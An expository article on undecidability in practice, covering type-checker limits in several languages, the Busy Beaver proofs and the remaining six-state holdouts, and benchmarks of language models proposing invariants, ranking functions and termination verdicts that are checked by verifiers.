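Java programmers are unlikely to write such code by accident. When Grigore automatically translated a small program for recognising patterns of letters into Java types, the translation produced more than a gigabyte of code, too much for Java's compiler to handle in a reasonable time. A hand-built version was only a few megabytes, but the compiler still took minutes to process strings of up to ten letters.

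An early version of Grigore's paper concluded that all Java type checkers have bugs. *Why does a Turing-complete type system make type checking undecidable?* (2017) points out that the later version claims only that a checker proved to give correct answers cannot also be guaranteed to finish.

### Haskell, Rust and TypeScript

Haskell's type classes and Rust's traits describe operations that a type supports, and rules can derive one type's support from another's. For example, a program can print a list if it can print the list's elements. Haskell normally requires a rule's conditions to be smaller than its conclusion, which guarantees that the compiler's search through the rules ends. Some useful rules break this requirement, so programmers can turn it off with an option called UndecidableInstances.

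Rust has no such requirement. *error[E0275]*, a page about the resulting error, gives this rule:

```
impl<T> MyTrait for T where Wrap<T>: MyTrait {}
```

Suppose a Rust program gives type T a trait if Wrap<T> has it. To check T, the compiler must check Wrap<T>, then Wrap<Wrap<T>>, and so on. It stops at its default limit of 128 levels and suggests raising the limit to 256, which can't help because the checks never end. *Rust's Type System is Turing-Complete* uses traits to run programs in a tiny language already known to be able to carry out any computation, which shows that traits can too.

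TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, has an undecidable type system because of conditional types, which choose between types according to a test and can refer to themselves. The TypeScript 4.5 release notes give the example of TrimLeft, which removes spaces from the start of a piece of text one at a time. It obviously finishes, but 50 spaces were enough to make earlier versions report that the type was "excessively deep and possibly infinite". If the self-reference is the last step, version 4.5 handles it more like a loop and allows about 1,000 repetitions.

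### Swift and the word problem

A Swift protocol lists what a type must provide, which can include other types. If a protocol requires types A and B that also follow the protocol, programmers can start from any type T that follows it and write names such as T.A, T.A.B and T.B.B.A, which behave like words in the letters A and B. Protocols can also contain equations, such as A.B == B.A. The compiler must then decide whether two names refer to the same type, which is the word problem without inverses. In 2020 Slava Pestov, who works on the compiler, showed in *Swift type checking is undecidable* that this problem can be undecidable for a protocol with only five types and seven equations.

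The compiler of the time tried to answer anyway, and its mistakes led to crashes and incorrect programs. Pestov replaced this part with one that uses Knuth–Bendix completion and rejects the protocol if completion reaches a limit. *The "Requirement Machine", a new generics implementation based on term rewriting* gives an example with the single equation X.Y.X == X.Y:

1. Turn it into a rule that replaces XYX with XY.
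2. Apply the rule to XYXYX. Rewriting the first three letters gives XYYX. Rewriting the last three gives XYXY, which simplifies to XYY. The results must be equal, so add a rule that replaces XYYX with XYY.
3. The new rule leads to another that replaces XYYYX with XYYY, and so on forever.

Yet this word problem is easy. Two names are equal exactly when they become the same after deleting every X that follows an XY, with any number of extra Y's in between. If the programmer adds a name W for X.Y, completion stops with three rules, which replace XY with W, WX with W, and WY with WW.

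Swift has another source of undecidability, which the compiler does not restrict. In *Termination checking for type substitution*, Pestov defines types that make the compiler run the Collatz loop. Simple mistakes can also cause endless substitution. If G<T>.A means T.A.A and X.A means G<X>, then G<X>.A becomes X.A.A, which is G<X>.A again. The compiler hangs or crashes on this example. Pestov thought it would be useful to detect simple cycles, but saw no great need to guarantee termination, since that would reject some programs that already work.

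### Equality in Lean

Types in the proof checker Lean can contain calculations. A list of length 2 + 3 has the same type as a list of length 5, and Lean has to evaluate the sum to check this. In 2019 Mario Carneiro proved that this kind of equality, *definitional equality*, is undecidable. Lean's functions normally have to terminate, but a proof may assume something false, such as that an endless process ends, and a calculation under that assumption can continue forever. Lean's checker is designed to be sound but is incomplete, so users sometimes have to prove an equality that it does not detect.

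### Limits, restrictions and annotations

Most of these compilers stop a search when it goes too deep or takes too many steps. A limit on total work is often called *fuel*. Lean measures fuel in "heartbeats", which count memory allocations instead of seconds, so a slow computer doesn't run out sooner than a fast one.

| Language | Source of undecidability | What stops the search | What the user gets |
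|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | Templates | Depth limit | An error with a chain of templates |
| Java | Subtyping with `? super` | Lack of stack memory | A compiler crash |
| Haskell | UndecidableInstances | Depth limit, 200 by default | "Reduction stack overflow" |
| Rust | Traits | Depth limit, 128 by default | "Overflow evaluating the requirement" |
| TypeScript | Conditional types | Limits on depth and total work | "Excessively deep and possibly infinite" |
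| Swift | Protocol equations | Limits on the number and size of rules | "Cannot build rewrite system for protocol" |
| Lean | Definitional equality | Limits on depth and heartbeats | A "deterministic timeout" |

A depth limit does not guarantee a quick answer. An early draft of the C++ standard recommended that compilers allow at least 17 levels, and cppreference's *Template Metaprogramming* gives the later recommendation as 1,024. Veldhuizen wrote a short program that stays within 17 levels, but each of its templates uses five others, so the compiler would have to generate more than 100 billion of them.

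When Rust's new trait solver reaches a limit, it does not abort immediately, so the compiler can leave one question unresolved and continue, according to the Rust Blog's *Rustc Trait System Refactor Initiative Update* (2023). Alden reported in *Rust's next-generation trait solver* (March 2026) that the solver was nearly finished.

Designers can also forbid the code that causes the problem. C# and Scala reject declarations, like the Java example above, that could make types grow without limit. This roughly limits Grigore's Turing machines to a finite tape, so his construction fails. Scala's type checking is still undecidable for other reasons. Hu and Lhoták (2019), in *Undecidability of D&lt;: and Its Decidable Fragments*, proved that a small part of the theory behind Scala 3 is undecidable, then found two restricted versions that are decidable.

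### How often real code reaches the limits

The evidence is mainly individual reports, which show that ordinary code can reach the limits but not how often it does. When Pestov described Swift's new method, he knew of one real project on which it failed, the database library RealmSwift. Its developers needed an extra equation to stop an endless chain of types. Swift's *SR 15792* records that with the first equation they tried, the library compiled but its tests did not, and that a longer equation appeared to be correct. *SR 16024* describes another failure, involving deeply nested collections, where the advice was to raise the limit.

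TypeScript users have also had problems. In a discussion copied by Lightrun, they asked for a way to change the compiler's built-in limits, which in 2021 were 50 nested steps and 5 million steps in total. According to TypeScript's *5.1 regression from 5.0*, one user found that after an upgrade to version 5.1, the compiler ran out of memory on a program that only imported the popular library lodash.

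As with SMT solvers, counting failures in finished projects would probably underestimate the problem. *A Type System for Julia* (2023) argues that undecidability is manageable if the features that cause it are rare, as in Java, or if programmers can easily understand the compiler's computation. C++ programmers use template computation deliberately, so for them it is a normal part of the language.

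### The case for decidable type checking

Some language designers still think decidability is worth the restrictions. *Semantically Separating Nominal Wyvern for Usability and Decidability* (2025) argues that clear restrictions let compilers and other tools help programmers better. In the forum post *Requirement Machine Failure?*, a programmer had code that worked in Swift 5.7 but not in 5.8, and couldn't tell from the error whether the code or the compiler was at fault. If a limit changes between versions, a program can break even though nobody has edited it.

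Undecidability can also be a security risk if a program checks types at runtime, because an attacker could supply types that make the check run forever. Java's generics do not currently require such checks, but Grigore warned that a proposed change to the language would introduce them.

Wrong answers from a type checker are more serious than failures to answer. *when can traits depend on themselves* (2026) attributes several soundness bugs in Rust to the lack of restrictions on recursive traits. These bugs are a reason to restrict recursion, but not necessarily to require decidability, since an undecidable type system can still be sound.

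The usual reply is that a decidable check can also take far too long. Hindley–Milner type inference takes exponential time in the worst case. Consider this ML program:

```
let x0 = fun z -> z
let x1 = (x0, x0)
let x2 = (x1, x1)
```

The function x0 returns its input unchanged, whatever its type. The next definition, x1, contains two copies of x0, and x2 contains two copies of x1. Each copy of x0 can work on a different type, so x1 has two independent parts and x2 has four. If the program continues in the same way, x30 has more than a billion.

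For Swift users, a type check that takes far too long is no better than one that never ends. The compiler's search for the types in a single expression should always end, but it can take exponential time, so the compiler gives up on some expressions. *Why Swift’s Type Checker Is So Slow* reports that programmers at Apple have learned to keep expressions short.

This shows that decidability is not enough, though it may still be useful. *Parametric Subtyping for Structural Parametric Polymorphism* (2023) proves that a flexible form of subtyping is undecidable, then develops a restricted version, aiming for both decidability and an algorithm that runs fast on practical problems. Not every user wants such restrictions. The programmer who reported in Lightrun's *TypeScripts Type System is Turing Complete* that TypeScript's type system was Turing-complete asked the developers not to restrict it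 for that reason.

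## How many small Turing machines have been settled one by one?

Busy Beaver researchers must determine whether each Turing machine of a given size halts, so they can't change a difficult machine the way a programmer can rewrite code that a type checker fails on. They have now done this for all machines with up to five states. At the end of October 2026, a few hundred kinds of six-state machine were still unresolved.

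### The Busy Beaver function

Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver problem in 1962. It concerns all Turing machines with n states and the symbols 0 and 1, each started on a tape filled with 0s. Some of these machines halt and the others run forever. S(n) is the largest number of steps any halting machine takes.

This machine has two states:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
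| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Halt |

It starts in state A and halts on its sixth step. No two-state machine runs longer and then halts, so S(2) = 6.

No program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem. To find out whether an n-state machine halts, we could compute S(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it hadn't halted by then, it never would. Starting on a blank tape is no real restriction, because a machine can begin by writing its own input. Although no program computes every value of S(n), each value depends on a finite number of machines, and the theorem doesn't rule out settling them all.

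In 1963 Radó wrote of the four-state case that "the situation seems to be entirely hopeless at present". Twenty years later Allen Brady published a proof that S(4) = 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and the next year Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum. An online collaboration of mostly amateur researchers completed that proof in 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes it.

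### From 17 trillion machines to 181 million

A five-state machine's table has ten entries, each either "halt" or one of 20 instructions, so there are 21¹⁰ possible tables, or almost 17 trillion. Most do not need separate treatment, because their machines never use some of the entries.

The proof therefore starts with an empty table and fills in an entry only when the machine reaches it. Suppose the first entry is "write 0, move right, stay in A". The machine then moves right forever and never uses the other nine entries, so one argument covers all 794 billion ways of filling them in. If a machine does reach an empty entry, the program counts it as halting there, then creates a new machine for each possible instruction. It also skips any machine that differs from one already included only in the names of its states or in swapping left and right. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

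The halting machines were easy to settle, since all but 183 of them stop within 4,100 steps. Most of the work was proving that the other 133 million never stop. To do this, the collaboration wrote *deciders*, programs that return "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown" for a given machine. Each machine goes through a series of deciders until one returns a definite result.

| Method | Machines settled | Share |
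|---|---|---|
| Short runs and loop detection | 175,373,810 | 96.69% |
| Patterns near the head | 6,005,142 | 3.31% |
| Repeated blocks | 6,577 | 0.004% |
| Runs of up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 | 0.0001% |
| Finite automata | 40 | Less than 0.0001% |
| Conversion to a machine already settled | 24 | Less than 0.0001% |
| Individual proofs | 13 | Less than 0.0001% |

Loop detection finds machines that return to an earlier configuration. It also finds machines that repeat the same actions while drifting along the tape, which are about six times as common.

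### Closed sets of configurations

Most of the other deciders look for a set of configurations that contains the starting one, contains no halting one, and is closed, meaning that no step leads out of it. Such a set is the equivalent of a loop invariant, and Busy Beaver researchers call it a *closed tape language*.

Here is a three-state example:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move left, go to B | Move right, stay in A |
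| B | Write 1, move right, go to C | Move left, stay in B |
| C | Halt | Move right, go to A |

The machine sweeps back and forth over a block of 1s that grows at both ends, so loop detection fails. It would halt only if it read a 0 in state C. Consider the set of configurations with these two properties:

- If the machine is in state B, the cell to the right of the head contains 1.
- If the machine is in state C, the head is reading 1.

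The starting configuration is in state A, so it belongs to the set. Whenever the machine enters or stays in B, it has just written a 1 and moved left, so the first property holds. It enters C only by moving right from B, onto a cell that contains 1 by the first property, so the second property holds too. The set is closed and the machine never halts.

The second method in the table finds sets like this automatically. It stores only the state and a few cells on either side of the head. When the head moves, a new cell comes into view, and the decider tries every pattern it has already recorded on that side. If the set stops growing before it includes a way to halt, this proves that the machine never halts. Some machines needed a version in which each cell also stores a record of the machine's earlier visits to it.

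Another decider handles machines with longer patterns by treating a block that repeats a few times in a row as if it could repeat any larger number of times. The hardest cases for deciders needed finite automata to describe the set. Researchers found these automata beforehand, in some cases by weeks of computer search, so the final proof only has to check them. The automata are witnesses, like the invariants a static analyser produces.

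### The last 13 machines

Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. Georgi Georgiev, a Bulgarian programmer also known as Skelet, had singled out all of them in 2003. Ten belong to two families of five similar machines each, and the other three are unlike any of the rest.

The machine Skelet #1 eventually repeats a loop that moves it along the tape, but the loop begins only after more than 10⁵¹ steps, and each round takes more than eight billion steps. A step-by-step simulation could never reach the loop, so researchers proved rules that skip over huge numbers of steps at once.

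Skelet #10 keeps two counters, one at each end of the tape, and writes numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers, such as 17 = 13 + 3 + 1. It would halt if the counters ever got out of sync, but they never do. Skelet #17, the last machine to be settled, transforms a list of numbers by complicated rules. Its proof takes almost 7,000 lines in the proof checker Coq, now called Rocq.

In spring 2024, a contributor known as mxdys formalised the whole argument in Coq, including the enumeration, which most of the collaboration had thought too slow to run inside a proof checker. It now takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only the 121 lines that define the problem and state the result. The four-state proof of 1983 was much harder to check, because Brady dealt with the last machines by studying long printouts until he was satisfied that none would stop. The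 Coq proof confirms Brady's value. BusyBeaverWiki reports that Marcelo Fornet and others finished translating the five-state proof into Lean in July 2026 with the help of Claude.

### Six states and Antihydra

With six states, even the halting machines are difficult. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt, which mxdys found in June 2025, takes more steps than the value of a tower of powers (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) with N twos in it, where N is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos.

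The main obstacle, however, is a machine called Antihydra, which researchers identified in June 2024. Its behaviour comes down to a simple game. Start with the number 8 and a score of 0, and repeat these steps:

1. If the number is even, add 2 to the score. If it is odd, subtract 1.
2. Multiply the number by 3/2 and round down.

Antihydra halts if and only if the score ever falls below zero. The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and the score after each is 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11, 10.

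If even and odd numbers keep appearing about equally often, the score rises by half a point per round on average. We can estimate the chance of halting by treating each round as a coin toss. Let r be the chance that the score ever falls one point below its present value. Half the time this happens in the next round. Otherwise the score rises by 2 and then has to fall by 3, which has probability r³. So r = ½ + ½r³, which gives r ≈ 0.618. From a score of s, the chance of ever halting is r to the power s + 1. Blanchard and colleagues use an exponent of more than a billion, which makes the chance less than 1 in 10^224,000,000.

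John Conway's word for such a conclusion was *probviously*, a blend of "probably" and "obviously". The conclusion is not a proof, because the numbers are not random and an unsuitable model can mislead. Blanchard and colleagues mention models that give certain machines a 100% chance of halting, although other researchers have proved that those machines never halt.

A closed set of the usual kind doesn't work for Antihydra. The obvious candidate would require the score to stay above some limit, but no limit is high enough. Starting from 2ᵏ + 1, the first k numbers are all odd. For example, 9 leads to 13, 19 and then 28. So for any score, there is a number that would bring it below zero. A proof has to show that the sequence starting from 8 never reaches such a number too early, and nobody has a usable description of which numbers the sequence reaches. The Collatz loop poses much the same difficulty.

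Researchers call machines like Antihydra *Cryptids*. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists several others with six states. Some of them almost certainly halt, based on probabilistic arguments that are not proofs, and one has an estimated 2/5 chance of halting. Other machines do not fit the Collatz pattern. One of them starts with a = 1 and b = 2 and halts if the two numbers ever become equal. At each step, it replaces the pair (a, b) with (a − b, 4b + 2) if a is at least b, and with (2a + 1, b − a) otherwise. Nobody knows whether a and b ever become equal.

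Blanchard and colleagues predict that S(6) will never be proved. They do so with some irony, since earlier forecasts of this kind failed, but they can point to a specific obstacle in Antihydra, a six-state machine that must be settled to determine S(6).

### The falling number of holdouts

The same kind of enumeration yields about 33 billion six-state machines. BusyBeaverWiki keeps dated lists of the *holdouts*, the machines that no method has yet settled. Many holdouts are equivalent, in that settling one also settles another, and the lists have not always treated equivalent machines the same way.

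| Date | Holdouts | Equivalent machines |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2023 | 181,851 | Counted separately |
| 13 May 2024 | 35,788 | Counted separately |
| 8 November 2024 | 4,408 | Some merged |
| 21 September 2025 | 1,691 | Some merged |
| 28 February 2026 | 1,214 | Some merged |
| 31 August 2026 | 999 | Merged |
| 30 September 2026 | 797 | Merged |
| 30 October 2026 | 608 | Merged |

The February figure also appears in a revised version of Blanchard and colleagues' paper. Part of the later fall came from better merging. In April 2026, for instance, the count dropped from 1,161 to 1,104, but only one settled machine appears in the notes on those lists. Without any merging, the October count is 1,303, or about one machine in 25 million. A separate informal count, which stood at 998, includes results not yet accepted for mxdys's list.

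The list shrank by 39% in September and October, much faster than before. BusyBeaverWiki attributes a large part of September's progress to AI. In August, mxdys had reported that a language model had written Rocq proofs for 52 machines, 18 of which were still under review, and helped find decider settings that settled another ten. People also contributed, for example by running holdouts with faster simulators until they halted. The published lists do not separate AI's work from people's, so it is hard to say how much of the fall is due to AI. The machines are also not all separate problems, since 31 of those settled in late September behave in similar ways.

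Neighbouring problems provide clearer evidence. For machines with two states and five symbols, contributors used GPT-6 and Aristotle, an AI theorem prover, to settle 22 of the last 59 holdouts, and mxdys confirmed the results in Rocq by 3 November. *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in the Coq proof for four states. This was easier than it sounds because people had already found the proof and divided it into lemmas.

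AI made the most progress on Fractran, a language Conway invented in which a program is a list of fractions. The program repeatedly multiplies a number by the first fraction that gives a whole number, and halts if none does. In late July 2026, 21,233 programs of size 23 were still holdouts. By 5 August, a contributor working with Claude had cut an unofficial list to 13 hard cases. Twelve are Cryptids with the same kind of drifting score as Antihydra.

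This suggests that AI can settle most of the merely complicated machines while leaving the Cryptids unsettled. The number of unsettled six-state machines may therefore keep falling quickly without bringing us any closer to knowing S(6).

### Beeping Busy Beavers

In August 2026, a contributor known as carrino used Claude to finish determining BBB(4), a value of a harder function. In the *Beeping Busy Beaver* problem, which Scott Aaronson proposed in 2020, each machine beeps whenever it is in one marked state. Some machines beep forever. Among the n-state machines that eventually stop beeping, BBB(n) is the latest step at which any of them beeps.

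Watching a machine halt proves that it halts, but a period of silence doesn't prove that it will never beep again. A machine has a last beep if there is some step after which it is always silent. Deciding whether such a step exists is a problem at the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, like deciding whether a machine halts on every input, so a device that computed S(n) for every n would not be enough to compute BBB(n) for every n.

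A four-state machine that halts does so within 107 steps, but BusyBeaverWiki gives BBB(4) as 32,779,478. Nick Drozd found the machine that reaches this value in 2021. After its last beep, it moves along the blank tape for ever without changing state.

The hard part was showing that no other machine gives its last beep later. In June 2025 there were 3,713 holdouts. The collaboration already had a partial Coq proof when carrino began work with Claude in July 2026, and its last 290 holdouts were settled by 2 August. The finished proof, like the one for S(5), is in Coq, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The result also shows that a harder class of problems can have manageable small cases. Four states are apparently too few to produce a Cryptid, even under the stricter question.

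### Machines that encode famous conjectures

People found the machine Antihydra first and turned it into a conjecture afterwards. They have also turned existing conjectures into machines. A 25-state machine can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, which would refute Goldbach's conjecture. A 15-state machine halts only if Paul Erdős was wrong to conjecture that every power of 2 above 256 contains the digit 2 when written in base 3.

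This works for any conjecture about all whole numbers that can be checked for each number in finite time. The Collatz conjecture is not of this form. A machine that tried each starting number in turn would get stuck on the first one that never reached 1, and would run for ever whether the conjecture was true or false.

In principle, anyone who knew S(25) could settle Goldbach's conjecture by running the 25-state machine for that many steps, but the number is far too large for this to work in practice. To prove the value of S(25), researchers would also first have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, along with every other problem that 25 states can encode.

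People keep finding smaller versions of such machines. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of a function of complex numbers, but it is equivalent to certain inequalities about whole numbers, which a machine can check one number at a time. An early version of this machine had 744 states, and in September 2026 Joseph Shunia published one with 120. Other machines search for contradictions in systems of axioms. One of them, described in a post by theHigherGeometer, has 192 states and looks for a contradiction in an alternative set theory called New Foundations.

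Shunia's machine never halts, because the Riemann hypothesis is true. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports the proof by Levent Alpöge and Claude, which Lean has checked. No decider could have been expected to discover this from the machine's table. The machine was settled as a by-product of work in number theory.

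## How much do learned heuristics and language models add?

Language models helped settle many Busy Beaver holdouts, and nobody had to trust the models because Rocq checked their proofs. Many program verifiers now divide the work this way, which researchers call *guess and check*. A model proposes an invariant or a ranking function, and a sound checker accepts or rejects it. A bad guess wastes time but cannot cause a wrong answer, so even an unreliable language model can do the guessing. Its value depends on how many programs it settles that conventional tools do not.

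### A failed guess and its repair

Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, use this program as an example:

```
x := 0
y := 100
while y > 0:
    x := x + 3
    y := y - 5
```

The task is to prove that x > y when the loop ends. The checker needs an invariant that holds at the start, that every pass preserves, and that implies x > y once y ≤ 0. A search might go like this:

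1. The model proposes x + y ≥ 60. This holds at the start, where the sum is 100. It is also strong enough, because if y ≤ 0 then x must be at least 60.
2. The checker looks for a pass that breaks the guess and finds one. From x = 0 and y = 60, the loop goes to x = 3 and y = 55, where the sum is only 58.
3. The checker sends this pair of states back. The next guess must either exclude the first state or include the second.
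4. The model proposes 5x + 3y = 300. This excludes the first state, where the left side is 180. It holds at the start, and each pass adds 15 and subtracts 15. When y ≤ 0, 5x is at least 300, so x is at least 60 and the checker accepts.

The first guess was true in every run, since x + y falls from 100 to 60 and then the loop ends. The checker rejected it because the checker could not rule out the state x = 0 and y = 60, which the program never reaches. A rejected guess can therefore be true but too weak to prove by induction on its own.

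### From examples to language models

In 2014 Pranav Garg and colleagues designed a learning method called ICE around such counterexamples. *LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three kinds ICE uses: states that the invariant must include, states that it must exclude, and pairs in which including the first state means including the second. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (2019) explains that without the pairs, the checker would have to guess which of the two states the learner got wrong. The learner fits a formula to all the examples so far, without access to the program's text.

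Code2Inv, from 2018, used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to build loop invariants that pass an SMT solver's check. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) reports that Code2Inv solved 92 of 133 test problems and that reasoning models paired with a solver now solve all 133. In 2022, Mirco Giacobbe, Daniel Kroening and Julian Parsert applied the idea to termination. They ran a program, trained a small network whose output decreased on every recorded pass through the loop, and used an SMT solver to check whether it decreased on all other passes.

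Language models can read the program itself. *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (Kamath et al., 2024) introduced Loopy, which collects many facts proposed by a model and repeatedly discards any that the remaining facts cannot support. The facts left at the end form an invariant, even if most of the guesses were wrong. Lemur, from the same year, treats an invariant it cannot yet prove as a new goal, asks the model for another invariant to help prove it, and backtracks if that fails.

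### Invariants: faster proofs, few new ones

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, asked whether such elaborate repairs are still necessary. Their system prompts a model for one invariant, then tries in parallel to prove the invariant and to prove the original claim assuming the invariant. If both proofs succeed, the claim holds.

They tested it on 866 C programs from SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. The baseline was UAutomizer, a leading conventional verifier that finds its own invariants. The table shows how many programs each system solved that UAutomizer did not solve in the same time, with GPT-5.2 as the model throughout.

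| System | Extra programs in 60 seconds | Extra programs in 500 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka, one guess | 21 | 1 |
| Quokka, best of eight guesses | 25 | 3 |
| Lemur | 13 | 2 |
| Clause2Inv, which recombines parts of guesses | 13 | 1 |

Given eight minutes, UAutomizer solved nearly every problem the models had helped with. On this sample, the models mostly made proofs faster, as learned clause selection does for Vampire. They can do more on problems chosen to be hard. On a set of programs that UAutomizer could not solve in ten minutes, Quokka solved 24 and Lemur 20.

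Many guesses were correct but useless. Wei and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the checks ran out of time and found that only seven of the invariants were wrong. In 23 cases the model had returned the claim to be proved, or something very close to it, and in nine it had proposed a trivial fact such as a simple bound. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports a similar result for the much older GPT-3.5, which found valid invariants for 75 of 106 programs. These let one verifier prove only 22 programs and another 36.

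Pinto and colleagues tried to train models to produce more useful invariants. UAutomizer's own invariants are too long to make good training data. For the program above, it produced a 603-character formula with 21 alternatives, which a language model condensed to 5x + 3y = 300. Pinto and colleagues condensed thousands of invariants this way, kept those that a verifier could prove and use, and trained small models on them. On 123 hard problems, their best model, with 14 billion parameters, reduced the average time per problem from 193 seconds to 163, as did GPT-5.2. UAutomizer alone ran out of time on 20 of these problems. In each run, GPT-5.2 settled two or three of the 20, and their model settled two to four.

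Fan and colleagues report a much larger advantage. Their system, LimICE, builds an invariant one fact at a time, so that each new fact can rely on the earlier ones. In the example above, x + y ≥ 60 would pass once 5x + 3y = 300 had been established, because y would then have to be a multiple of 5. LimICE solved 349 of 367 problems with linear arithmetic, at least 86 more than any tested system without a language model, and 47 of 50 with nonlinear arithmetic, at least 27 more. But the systems without a language model were research tools for learning or generating invariants, and they did not include UAutomizer. Most of the problems also came from collections whose programs average 18 lines, compared with 52 in Wei and colleagues' test. The result is good evidence that language models guess invariants better than earlier learning methods, but weaker evidence that they beat the best conventional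 verifiers.

### Ranking functions: a clearer gain

The results for termination are more favourable. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, published in October, describe a system called Rainfall and illustrate it with this loop:

```
while x > 0:
    x := x - y
    y := y + 1
```

If y starts out negative, x rises at first, and no linear ranking function works. The model proposed the two-phase pair (−y, x − 2), in which −y should fall until it is negative and x − 2 should fall after that. UAutomizer, acting as the checker, found a counterexample at x = 1 and y = 1, where the loop is still running but both quantities are already −1. The model then changed x − 2 to x, and the proof succeeded.

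*Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (Medley and Manolios, 2026) gives a different proof for an equivalent program. In the notation used here, (y − 1)² + 2x falls by 1 on every pass. A tool restricted to linear functions could not find this function or a single linear one that works, but a language model can try functions of any form.

Li and colleagues tested Rainfall on 358 C programs known to terminate, using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a limit of 30 minutes per program.

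| Tool | Programs proved to terminate |
|---|---|
| Rainfall | 333 |
| Loopy, with the same model | 314 |
| PROTON | 311 |
| UAutomizer | 283 |
| AProVE | 282 |

PROTON, UAutomizer and AProVE took the first three places for termination at SV-COMP (2026). Rainfall and PROTON together proved 346 programs, so each proved some that the other did not. PROTON also contains a small language model trained to propose ranking functions, but it contributed nothing here because the rest of PROTON could solve all 15 programs that the model solved on its own.

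The test is limited because every program had a single loop and terminated, and some programs appeared in both of the collections that made up the 358.

Most of Rainfall's success came from the model's first attempt, which was enough to solve 145 of the 170 programs in one collection. Allowing more attempts, with no feedback except that the last one was wrong, raised this to 155, and adding the reasons for each rejection raised it to 161. Of the nine programs that Rainfall failed on, three had ranking functions that the checker, UAutomizer, could verify in ten minutes but not in the one minute allowed.

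*LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, asks the model for an upper limit on how many times the loop can run, which is an easier task. Its system, LIFT, proved that 152 of 171 programs terminate. In Li and colleagues' test, with DeepSeek and at most six queries per program, LIFT proved termination for 140 of 170.

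Medley and Manolios combined a language model with the theorem prover ACL2s, which has its own termination analysis. The models they used, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, could prove that difficult functions terminate, but often failed on trivial combinations of functions that they could handle one at a time. So Medley and Manolios had ACL2s split each function into its individual loops and asked the model only about those. The combined system solved 39% more problems than the better model alone, and more than three times as many as ACL2s alone.

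More feedback did not always help. Both models did best when they were given the latest error but no history of earlier attempts. On hard problems, gpt-oss-120b sometimes got stuck. In one case it tried the constants 3121, 3122, 3123 and so on in the same formula until it used up its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once.

### LLMs versus the Halting Problem

These systems accept an answer only after a checker verifies it. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) removed the checker for one kind of answer and tested how well language models can read a program and predict whether it terminates.

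They used all 2,328 valid termination problems from SV-COMP 2025. Each is a C program, and the question is whether it stops on every input. About 66% of the programs do. The models could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". With "does not terminate" they also had to supply a witness, a graph describing a path into a loop and round it that the program can follow for ever. UAutomizer checked the witnesses. The scoring followed the competition's rules:

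| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "does not terminate" with a valid witness | +1 |
| Correct "does not terminate" with an invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

Under these rules, answering "terminates" is worth the risk only if the chance of being right is above 32/34, or about 94%. A model that guesses freely can score badly even if it is usually right. To make the models more cautious, Sultan and colleagues took ten answers from each model for every program. If all the definite answers agreed, they used that answer, and otherwise they recorded "unknown".

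| Tool or model | Score with one answer | Score with ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,685 | |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer | 3,334 | |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| AProVE | 2,219 | |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

The maximum score was 4,079. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third, behind PROTON. Voting helped the weaker models most because it turned many of their heavily penalized mistakes into "unknown".

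Small differences between these scores mean little. The competition gives its four categories of programs equal weight, although one has 1,822 programs and another only 34. Under its formula, wrongly answering "terminates" for one program in the smallest category lowers a score by about 550 points, more than three times the gap between GPT-5 and PROTON.

The models were much worse at justifying their answers. When they correctly answered that a program could run forever, GPT-5 gave a valid witness only 41.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 40.7%. The witness graphs were usually well formed, but UAutomizer could not confirm that they described an endless run. These figures may be somewhat too low, because the official competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it.

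Part of the difficulty was the format. Sultan and colleagues also asked for a simpler explanation: a condition describing which inputs make the program run for ever. For a loop that keeps adding 2 to x as long as x is even, the condition is that x starts out even. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right condition 87% of the time, compared with 80% for valid graphs. On another 40 programs, whose conditions involved products or squares, it was right 77% of the time. An SMT solver compared the model's condition with one written by a person, so a match did not itself prove that the program runs for ever.

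### Length, cost and memorisation

The models did worse on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 correctly said would terminate averaged about 4,400 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while those it wrongly said would terminate averaged about 13,500. Length may not be the cause, since longer programs also tend to be more complicated. GPT-5 made almost no mistakes on simple loops but failed on about 15% of a group of multi-threaded programs, in which several tasks run at once.

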